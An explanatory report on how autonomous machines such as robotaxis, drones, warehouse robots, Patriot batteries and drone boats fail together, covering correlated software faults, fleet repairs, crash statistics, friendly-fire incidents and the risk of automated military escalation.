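If copies of one program fail together, an obvious remedy is to use programs from different suppliers. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of this idea in 1986. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program independently from the same specification. The program had to analyse simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

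The individual programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave wrong results on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to joint failures on only about 126 inputs.

The published counts also allow a comparison closer to two machines meeting. The table averages over all 351 possible pairs of different programs.

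| Pair | Inputs per million on which both fail |
|---|---|
| Two copies of one program | 702 |
| Two different programs, as measured | 13 |
| Two different programs, if failures were independent | 0.4 |

Separate authorship cut joint failures by a factor of about 50, but they were still roughly 36 times as frequent as they would have been if failures were independent. By the earlier formula, about 2% of failures were shared.

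The students didn't need to copy each other to fail together, because some inputs were simply harder than others. For example, the specification required programs to compare angles, and one mistake was to compare their cosines instead. This is valid in exact arithmetic but can give a wrong answer once a computer rounds the numbers. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had described the general effect in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. For two programs written separately,

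P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose two companies' cars fail only in heavy rain, which affects one encounter in 100, and each car independently fails in one of every 100 rainy encounters. Each car then fails in one encounter in 10,000 overall. But both fail in one encounter in a million, a hundred times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would predict, even though the companies share no code.

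Supporters of using several versions, notably Algirdas Avižienis, objected that the students had not followed the strict development rules the method required. The programs were also small, and random inputs to a radar problem are very different from traffic. The experiment therefore can't supply a value of β for cars or drones. Its main finding is harder to dismiss, because the explanation for it applies to any task where some cases are more difficult than others.

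Mixing suppliers should help, then, but multiplying the two failure rates together won't reliably give the chance that both fail at once. Companies may buy the same sensors, use the same maps or train their models on similar recordings, all of which raise the share of failures they have in common. Using different equipment may help more than having different people write the software. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that two designs can fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. A car that relies on cameras and one that relies on radar might come close to this in fog.

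On a street with machines from several companies, the machines may share fewer blind spots but get into more standoffs, because they may not all use the same method for passing each other.

### Repairing a whole fleet

When identical machines share a fault, one repair can be applied to all of them. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded that same day by changing its maps and weather controls to keep all 3,791 driving systems away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. One human driver's experience of a flooded road, by contrast, does very little for other drivers. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May.

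The benefit of correcting a fault in every machine could, over time, outweigh the danger of shared faults. If a company finds each fault after one or two incidents and corrects it across the fleet, the fleet's failure rate falls with each incident. This depends on the early incidents being minor and the corrections working.

The school bus repair may not have worked. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by November 17, 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, noting that most of the reported incidents had occurred after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The period after the repair was much longer than the two months before it, so a majority doesn't prove that the rate stayed the same. Some of the later incidents may also have had other causes. But cars were still passing stopped school buses, and any flaw in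 the repair would be present in every affected car.

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from a faulty update, especially where machines meet. If a fraction f of a fleet of cars has the new version and cars meet at random, both cars have it in f² of encounters. That is one encounter in 400 when 5% of cars are updated, and one in four when half are. In every other encounter, at least one car still runs the old software and may be able to prevent a collision.

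Releasing an urgent repair in stages leaves the old fault on the road for longer. Waymo released its correction for the school bus fault over 12 days. It knows of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, the latest from November 14, nine days after the release began.

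## How collisions between machines hurt people, and how often they have

Most of the collisions described so far hurt nobody, because the machines were slow, empty or both. People get hurt when an impact jolts someone aboard, a machine falls or slides onto someone nearby, a fire starts, or stopped machines delay an ambulance or fire engine. Even a collision at walking pace can start a fire or block a street.

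### People aboard

A crash injures the people inside a vehicle mainly by changing their speed very quickly. If two vehicles with masses m₁ and m₂ crumple and stick together, the speed of the first changes by

Δv₁ = closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

When one Waymo drove into the side of another at Phoenix airport in July 2025, the closing speed (how fast the gap between them was shrinking) was about 5 mph, or 2.2 m/s. The cars weighed about the same, so each car's speed changed by only about 1 m/s. The crash report filed with NHTSA lists no injuries or airbag deployments. Two cars that meet head-on at 9 m/s each, as in the earlier example of the bend, would each lose all 9 m/s.

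A collision does more harm to the lighter vehicle because its speed changes more. If a 2-tonne car hits a 20-tonne lorry at a closing speed of 15 m/s, the car's speed changes by 13.6 m/s and the lorry's by 1.4 m/s. California lifted its ban on driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) in 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Driverless cars and lorries may therefore soon share roads there.

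A crash involving two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix on November 16, 2026, put three people in hospital, but the robotaxis did not cause it. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* combines Waymo's statement with local news reports. Both Waymos had stopped at an intersection when an oncoming vehicle hit one of them at speed. The impact pushed that Waymo into the next lane, where it hit the second Waymo, and also into the vehicle behind it. ABC15's *Three hospitalized after SUV seen colliding with multiple Waymo vehicles in Phoenix* (2026) identifies the oncoming vehicle as an SUV. Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reported that one person had life-threatening injuries and two had lesser ones. The SUV's driver was the most badly hurt. Police said that speed may have contributed, but they had no estimate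 of the SUV's speed.

This counts as a machine-to-machine collision because the two Waymos touched, but the SUV would have pushed one car into the other in the same way if human drivers had been waiting at the light. Neither Waymo's software had misjudged the other car or failed to settle which car would go first. If the SUV and the first Waymo weighed the same and stuck together, the Waymo would have moved at about half the SUV's original speed just after the impact, whatever its software did.

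### Falling and deflected machines

Ignoring air resistance, a machine of mass m that falls from height h lands with speed v and energy E:

v = √(2gh)

E = mgh

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². One of the 36 kg Amazon drones that shut down over Oregon fell 66 m, which gives

v = √(2 × 9.81 × 66) ≈ 36 m/s

E = 36 × 9.81 × 66 ≈ 23,000 J

Without air resistance, the drone would land with 23 kJ of energy, the same as a 1,500 kg car at about 12 mph. If its terminal velocity were 40 m/s, air resistance would reduce its landing speed to about 30 m/s and its energy to 16 kJ, which would still very probably kill a person it hit squarely. The fall takes about four seconds.

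Whether a falling drone hits anyone depends on how many people are outdoors below:

expected number of people hit = danger area × people per unit of area

Suppose a large falling drone hits anyone within 1 m of where it lands, an area of about 3 m². In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, a tenth of them outdoors, about one fall in 640 would hit someone. Over a crowd with one person per square metre, each fall would hit about three people.

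On December 21, 2024, drones collided beside a crowd at a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Show drones fit the definition of an autonomous machine only loosely, because they follow paths computed in advance. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five of the 500 drones did not accept their launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi and restarted the whole fleet. The crew removed two drones that still showed a fault. The rest showed green, but nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths. The drones rose unevenly, shifted position and height as they moved into their first picture, and hit one another.

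A separate mistake put the audience within reach of the drones. The operator, Sky Elements, found from the drones' logs that the whole show had been rotated by 7°, which brought the geofence, the drones' virtual boundary, too close to the crowd. A 7° rotation moves a point 100 m from the centre by about 12 m. The crew had also set the fence to 5 m instead of the company's standard 1 m. With the correct safety area, the same collisions might have damaged only drones. The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't give a probable cause.

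One drone hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed surgery, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*, and his parents said it was open-heart surgery, Fox News (2025) reported. The drone weighed about 1 kg and probably couldn't fall much faster than 20 m/s. At that speed, its kinetic energy would be about 200 J, less than a hundredth of the Amazon drone's. However, the NTSB describes one drone "streaking towards the audience", so its motors may have added speed.

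The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show, judging this safer than taking the steps to pause it and land them. The FAA later suspended a remote pilot's licence over multiple safety violations at the event.

On the ground, a collision can push a machine into bystanders. A car knocked sideways at 10 m/s slides about 8 m if its tyres slow it at 6 m/s², easily far enough to reach the pavement from the nearest lane. A collision can also throw a person into the path of another vehicle, as it did to the pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. In September 2025 a motorcycle hit a turning Waymo from behind, and the impact threw the rider in front of another car. The rider died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). On the water, people in nearby crewed boats face a similar danger, and a US Navy support boat has capsized during a test with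 an autonomous boat.

### Fire

Most drones and electric cars run on lithium-ion batteries. If an impact crushes a cell, the layers inside it can touch and short-circuit. The cell then heats up and can ignite the cells next to it, so a fire may start well after a mild collision. The two Amazon drones that hit a crane in Arizona both caught fire.

On July 16, 2021, three grocery-picking robots collided at the online supermarket Ocado's warehouse in Erith, London, and started a fire. About 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived (Bateman, *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*). The London Fire Brigade sent 15 engines and about 100 firefighters, who had the fire under control by 2:17 the next morning (The Independent, *Major fire breaks out at Ocado warehouse after three robots collide*). Nobody was hurt. Ocado cancelled thousands of orders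 (Hellard, *Ocado bot collision causes warehouse fire*), and some customers who were isolating with Covid said they had been relying on them. Ocado did not explain in its statement why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire.

The Erith fire damaged less than 1% of the grid on which the robots run, and Ocado credited its sprinklers and other planned fire protection. In February 2019, a fault in a battery charging unit at its Andover warehouse set fire to a robot's plastic lid, and the whole building burned down. No collision was involved, and The Independent puts the loss at about £110 million. Two fires in different buildings can't prove that the protection at Erith made the difference, but the Andover fire shows that a robot fire can destroy a warehouse. Many people may be inside even when robots do much of the work, as the 800 at Erith were.

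Evidence of fires after robotaxi crashes is more limited. OECD's *Waymo Autonomous Vehicles Involved in Injury and Fire Incidents* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a rear-end collision in Atlanta that involved a Waymo, caused a fire and injured two people. The entry doesn't make clear which vehicle hit the other.

### Blocked emergency access

A minor collision between two robotaxis can injure nobody at the scene but still harm someone elsewhere by delaying an ambulance. Both cars may stay where they are until an employee arrives, and if they block a narrow street, the ambulance may have to find another route. Without CPR, the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by roughly 7 to 10 percent with each minute before defibrillation, so a two-minute delay would cut it by about a sixth.

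San Francisco's fire department logged about 50 written reports of driverless cars interfering with its work between January and early August 2023, according to the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Cars had blocked crews on their way to emergencies, obstructed fire stations, entered emergency scenes, and hit or nearly hit staff or equipment. The city had no separate category for cars that had stopped after touching another robotaxi. The total is probably too low, because Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars got in the way and busy firefighters had to write down each incident.

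California adopted stricter rules in 2026 after more robotaxis stalled in intersections and obstructed emergency vehicles (NBC Palm Springs' *Robotaxis Can’t Run from the Law* (2026)). Companies must respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order to leave, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. A car with a broken wheel or a damaged sensor probably needs a tow truck, which is unlikely to arrive within two minutes.

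### Collisions between driverless cars on record

US federal and California crash reports, together with companies' statements, show at least seven contacts between two robotaxis.

| Date | Cars | What happened | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2023 | Cruise and Cruise | Two minor sideswipes | Not stated |
| By mid-2025 | Waymo and Waymo | Contact while one car was in a parking space | Not stated |
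| June 2025, Mesa | Waymo and Waymo | A passenger's open door hit a stopped car's mirror | None |
| July 2025, Phoenix | Waymo and Waymo | Contact while leaving neighbouring parking stalls | None |
| December 2025, San Francisco | Waymo and Waymo | Contact during a multi-point turn | Both cars were empty |
| November 2026, Phoenix | Waymo and Waymo | An SUV pushed one stopped car into another | Three people in hospital |

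Each of these seven collisions involved two cars from the same company. People triggered two of them, in Mesa and in Phoenix in 2026. The driving software may have been at fault in the other five, although the sideswipes may have involved cars with a safety driver. Nobody is known to have been seriously hurt in those five.

The table excludes an eighth, similar collision between two Cruise cars in San Francisco in June 2018, because a person was driving the car at fault (Hard Working Trucks, *Autonomous vehicles crash together in California*, 2018).

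The real number of contacts is probably higher. The federal order on crash reporting applies only to publicly accessible roads, according to NHTSA, so it leaves out bumps inside a company's depot. Since June 2025, it has also set a minimum level of property damage for reports. Companies black out parts of many reports, and the database has no shared incident number to link the reports on two driverless cars in the same crash.

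### How often robotaxis crash

There are too few collisions between robotaxis to calculate a useful rate, but the evidence on robotaxi crashes of all kinds is much better. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers.

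Robotaxi companies had to report even tiny contacts, whereas human drivers don't report half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the federal crash descriptions from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. After they removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and other unsuitable cases, 736 crashes involving several companies' cars remained. They judged 159 of these (22%) to be definitely or possibly serious enough to report, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

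Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on similar roads, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on just two crashes.

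Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% below the human rate, partly because 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed were empty. Only property was damaged in 25 of those 31 crashes, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the Waymo had people aboard. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the others, there would have been about 40% more injury crashes. Waymo's rate would still have been about 74% below the human one, so empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

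The comparison has other weaknesses. Waymo drove in only parts of each urban area, while the human figures cover the whole area, and the researchers couldn't match the time of day. Judging which crashes a person would report is subjective. But the researchers counted every Waymo crash that a person might have reported and made no allowance for crashes that human drivers hid, and both choices make Waymo look worse. The overall result is convincing for Waymo's cars on these roads. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than human drivers' doesn't by itself make a car "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

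The data are too limited to show how often driverless cars kill people. No Waymo was in a fatal crash during the study period, but human drivers had only 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 in 50 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had the same rate, there would be a one in three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance.

A writer for the newsletter Understanding AI read the reports on 78 more recent and more serious crashes, which happened between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. Each crash involved a driverless Waymo and either injured someone or set off an airbag.

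| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Nothing hit the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault mixed or unclear | 4 |

Most of these crashes were probably not Waymo's fault, but the review relied on the company's own descriptions and had no comparison group. The many rear-end crashes could suggest that Waymos brake too suddenly. In a comparison that partly tests this, Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle crashes, other drivers ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often per mile than into the back of human-driven cars. The confidence interval just includes no difference, so Waymos may not be hit from behind less often, but there is no sign that they are hit more often.

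Understanding AI found that Waymo's likely mistakes mostly involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not approved to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV swung around it and hit a pickup, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m). Two people in the pickup complained of back pain. Neither vehicle touched the Waymo. In Arizona that November, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, and it stayed there for more than eight minutes. In 2023, by contrast, Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still.

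### Missing mileage

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that volunteers its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. The federal order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate other companies' crash rates, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains.

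Zoox, for example, had 10 crashes in the IIHS data that a person might have reported, including some with a safety driver. That would be 5 crashes per million miles, worse than the human average, if its cars had driven 2 million miles, but 1 per million, better than Waymo's rate, if they had driven 10 million. Both mileages are hypothetical, and readers can't tell from the crash reports alone which is closer to the real figure. Tesla also blacks out its descriptions of crashes, so readers can't judge what its cars did. In China, Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, has announced its mileage, but the government doesn't publish crash data.

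California's 2026 rules require companies to report miles travelled, along with system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. This should make rates available for more companies, but only in California. Mileage also doesn't show how often two robotaxis meet, which is needed to calculate the risk of a collision between them.

### Rare faults across a fleet

An average crash rate covers only the faults that occurred while researchers were counting. Suppose a fault that makes many cars in a fleet crash on the same day occurs about once in ten years. The chance that a study lasting 3.5 years misses it is

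e^(−3.5/10) ≈ 70%

Driving more miles in those years doesn't help much in estimating the risk of failures triggered by a date, a rare storm or a bad update, because every car meets the trigger at the same time. Fifty million miles include many ordinary junctions but few software releases or city-wide power cuts.

How much such a fault would matter depends on how many cars crash. At Waymo's measured rate, a fleet of 4,000 cars that drives a total of 500,000 miles a day would have about 234 crashes a year. If the fault happens once every ten years and makes 1% of the cars crash, it adds 40 crashes, or less than 2% to the decade's total. If it makes half of them crash, it adds 2,000, which nearly doubles the total and could overwhelm a city's ambulances in a single day. In years without the fault, the crash rate would be the same in both cases.

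At the start of April 2026, Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped across the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and this seems to have caused several crashes. Two months earlier, the company had announced that its cars had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver.

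## Military machines: wrong targets, collisions and escalation

There are no crash rates like Waymo's for military machines, because armed forces rarely publish how often they use them or what goes wrong. Much of the best evidence comes from a few accidents serious enough to prompt an official inquiry. Two of these involved the Patriot, the air defence system whose clock error let a missile through at Dhahran in 1991. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side.

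### Friendly aircraft classified as missiles

A Patriot battery has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who has worked on the system on and off since the late 1970s, explains these modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The Patriot fits the definition of an autonomous machine in automatic mode, and its software still strongly influences what the crew shoots at in semi-automatic mode.

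Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet had begun descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both airmen, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

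The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were far too broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, instead of only those known to be a threat from Iraq. An aircraft descending normally towards an airfield could therefore match them. The software applied the criteria correctly, so the error was in its specification.

A radio system called IFF (identification friend or foe) should have caught the mistake. The battery sends a coded query, and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies automatically. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query, probably because its equipment had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through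 a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning isolation from headquarters, not automatic mode.

A working IFF reply would have prevented the launch. A delay in firing would probably have prevented it too, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence (DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)).

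After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready. According to Hawley, this failed on April 2, when electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The battalion's tactical director ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

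According to Central Command's published summary, two batteries misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and soldiers violated launch procedures, but the summary doesn't explain the misidentification (NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). Hawley, by contrast, maintains that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both could be right if the training had diverged from the written procedures. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, which Hawley considers unfair hindsight. His account better explains why the safeguard failed. It worked only if the director remembered, when there was least time to think, which mode the batteries were in.

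### Few enemies among many friends

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign. In that time, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their 11 engagements were mistakes. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that rate unacceptable.

A very small error rate is enough to produce this result. Let N be the number of friendly flights, f the chance that a flight ends in a mistaken launch, and M the number of enemy missiles engaged. Then

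share of engagements that hit friends = fN / (fN + M)

Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is an error rate of about 1 in 20,500. With the same traffic, that rate would have to fall to about 1 in 450,000 to cut the share of engagements that were mistakes from 18% to 1%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the share would have been only 0.2% at the original error rate.

A setting that suits one war can be dangerous in another. The Defense Science Board describes the Patriot's operating procedure as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks. An Army briefing reported that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skill at keeping track of aircraft (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)).

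The board recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for permission. The Army later changed its training so that crews practise similar incidents and learn to question the software's classifications. Hawley still doubts that people can reliably supervise a system that is nearly always right. The NTSB reached the same conclusion about Uber's safety driver.

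### Drone boats off California

In July 2025, a small autonomous boat built by Saronic stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second autonomous boat, built by BlackSea Technologies, hit the Saronic boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, according to videos obtained by Reuters. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the BlackSea boat approached at high speed, rode up on a wave just before impact and seemed to continue on its course.

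A few weeks earlier, on June 23, a support boat was towing another BlackSea boat when the towed boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers picked up the captain, who declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. The Maritime Executive identifies the human error in the capsizing as an accidental command that started the engine. In the collision, a software fault may explain why one boat stalled, but not why the other failed to avoid it. The second boat may not have detected the first, or its software may have predicted that the stalled boat would move away. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

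After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris told Reuters that it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause doesn't show that L3Harris's software was at fault.

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported on another Navy test off California, held that May, in which more than a dozen drone boats running software from the defence company Anduril rejected commands and sat idle. Idling is meant as a safe response to a fault, but the July collision shows that a stopped boat becomes an obstacle for every other boat in the exercise.

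### From an accident to a war

All these machines belonged to the same side or to allies, who could compare notes afterwards. Some researchers worry about what would happen if the machines belonged to rivals. Their argument has four steps:

1. As rival states send more autonomous machines into the same waters and airspace, some will collide or fire by mistake.
2. The state on the receiving end may take the accident for a deliberate order.
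3. Its machines may respond automatically before any official can check.
4. People may then die in a conflict that neither government chose.

CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, argues that autonomous machines could escalate a conflict even if they work properly. A human officer can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous machine carries out its programmed response even when its commander would have wanted it to hold back. Commanders can't foresee every encounter, so in a crisis they may find themselves committed to actions they no longer want. Horowitz and Scharre also argue that fear of falling behind could push states to skip testing and to remove people from decisions that rivals have automated.

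Scharre calls the extreme case a "flash war" and devotes part of his book *Army of None* (2018) to it. He models the idea on the stock market's "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. That afternoon the Dow Jones index of US shares fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, mostly within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss.

Two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced the 2010 flash crash largely to trading programs reacting to one another. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold even faster. In one 14-second period, high-speed traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200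 to their holdings. Researchers have since disputed how much the one large sale mattered, but not that automated trading sped up the fall.

### Where the analogy fails

The crash ended after the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. A flash war would be harder to stop or undo, because rival armed forces have no exchange between them that can halt both sides at once, and nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship.

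In another respect the analogy exaggerates the danger, because weapons take much longer to arrive than trades. Suppose each side automatically answers an attack with g times the force of the last one. After n replies, the force is

force = first attack × gⁿ

The exchange dies out if g is below 1, but if g is above 1 it grows until someone intervenes or the weapons run out. The number of replies depends on how long each takes. The table assumes that officials need two minutes to step in, that missiles fly at 1,000 m/s and that detection takes no time. These values are invented for illustration.

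| Distance between the two sides | Replies in two minutes | Last reply if g = 0.9 | Last reply if g = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 60 | 0.002 times the first attack | 304 times |
| 10 km | 12 | 0.28 times | 3.1 times |
| 50 km | 2 | 0.81 times | 1.2 times |

If the opposing machines were 50 km apart, officials would face a crisis only slightly larger than the one that started it. They would be far too late if the distance were 2 km, though most boats and drones would run out of weapons long before the sixtieth reply. A flash war is therefore most plausible between large groups of machines that already operate close together, or in cyberspace, where distance hardly matters.

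### Will rivals' machines collide?

Opposing uncrewed military machines now come within range of each other. According to CNAS, uncrewed aircraft and boats have already figured in incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. In September 2026, The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Wins "World's First" Unmanned-Vessel Naval Battle* reported that a Ukrainian drone boat had defeated a Russian one. That was a deliberate attack in an existing war, so it isn't evidence of how accidents start wars.

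Nobody has published a case of two autonomous machines from rival states colliding by accident in peacetime. Such a collision could easily stay secret, since both sides might prefer not to reveal what their machines were doing.

### Will a state take an accident for an order?

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a US F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft. The pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it, but it belonged to a US Patriot battery, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. A person mistook a machine's routine action for a hostile one and responded with force, so keeping a person in charge of the response isn't enough to prevent such mistakes.

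Establishing the facts of an incident can take far longer than responding to it. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, Thomas Ricks reported at the time in an article kept by the AI Incident Database. The United States owned both the jet and the batteries, whereas in an incident between rivals, each government would have only its own half of the evidence.

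Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander, explains in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) why this problem could be especially serious between the United States and China. An incident would probably happen in waters or airspace that China claims, so the two governments would already disagree about who had a right to be there. China has often rebuffed US efforts to restore military communication links, which would be the quickest way to explain an accident.

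The rules for uncrewed machines are also less settled. *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics*, from the US research organisation CNA, gives the example of an American underwater drone that China seized in 2016. China said the drone was a hazard to navigation, and the United States called the seizure unlawful. China returned the drone within days, and the disagreement did not lead to violence.

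### Will machines respond before anyone can check?

The F/A-18 shootdown is the best evidence that an automatic weapon can kill someone before its operators have understood the situation. But the Patriot only fired at an apparent threat and did not attack whoever might have launched it. An exchange between states requires automatic weapons that strike back at the other side's forces, and none of the accidents described here involved one.

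In a 2020 article, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, similarly considers defensive systems less likely to cause escalation than offensive ones, although they may hit a civilian aircraft by mistake. It sees a greater problem in cyber and electronic warfare, where a defender who waits for a person to approve each response will be too late.

Pressure to automate could grow just when automation is most dangerous. Shugart argues that in naval warfare the side that lands the first effective missile salvo has usually won, so each side has a strong reason to fire early if it believes an attack has begun. A commander who expects a salvo within minutes has good reason to switch ship defences to automatic. The Patriot crews did the same for ballistic missiles.

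### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the US research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies, and both sides had many autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. An article by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the game move by move.

| Move | Result |
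|---|---|
| A US cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system | Little effect |
| Japan and the United States hold an exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands, with ship missile defences fully autonomous | China only watches |
| China's AI sends a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port | The blockade fails, and the US players can't see its purpose |
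| China begins unrestricted submarine operations | An uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sinks |
| Japan and the United States send anti-submarine forces | China shoots down uncrewed aircraft |
| Japan and the United States sink a crewed Chinese submarine | First deaths |
| China launches a full missile attack on the Japanese and US fleets | Casualties, and the fleets withdraw |

The game ended there, but the US players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

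The move-by-move account only partly fits RAND's conclusion about speed. People were confused about the destroyer because they couldn't interpret an AI's choice. The fighting escalated from wrecked machines to dead sailors when the Japanese and US players decided that China had gone too far. The Sasakawa article puts more weight on misunderstanding and on how readily China attacked uncrewed targets. The game therefore supports the claim that machines can make a crisis harder to read. Because the opening moves were all deliberate, it doesn't test whether an accidental collision could start one.

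RAND also compared how the two sides combined people and machines. Japan and the United States mostly had people making decisions and machines at the front, which made escalation less likely and mistakes less harmful. China relied more on machines for decisions and had people at the front, including the submarine's crew. This was more dangerous because decisions came quickly and the losses were human lives. It also gave China the initiative, so a state that adopts the safer arrangement may feel at a disadvantage.

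This was one game, and other players might have made different choices.

### Does losing a machine lower the pressure to retaliate?

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this question in a way that was closer to an experiment. He divided 28 people with national security experience, mostly military, into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. For four randomly chosen teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three, it was a similar aircraft with a crew of four, all of whom died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

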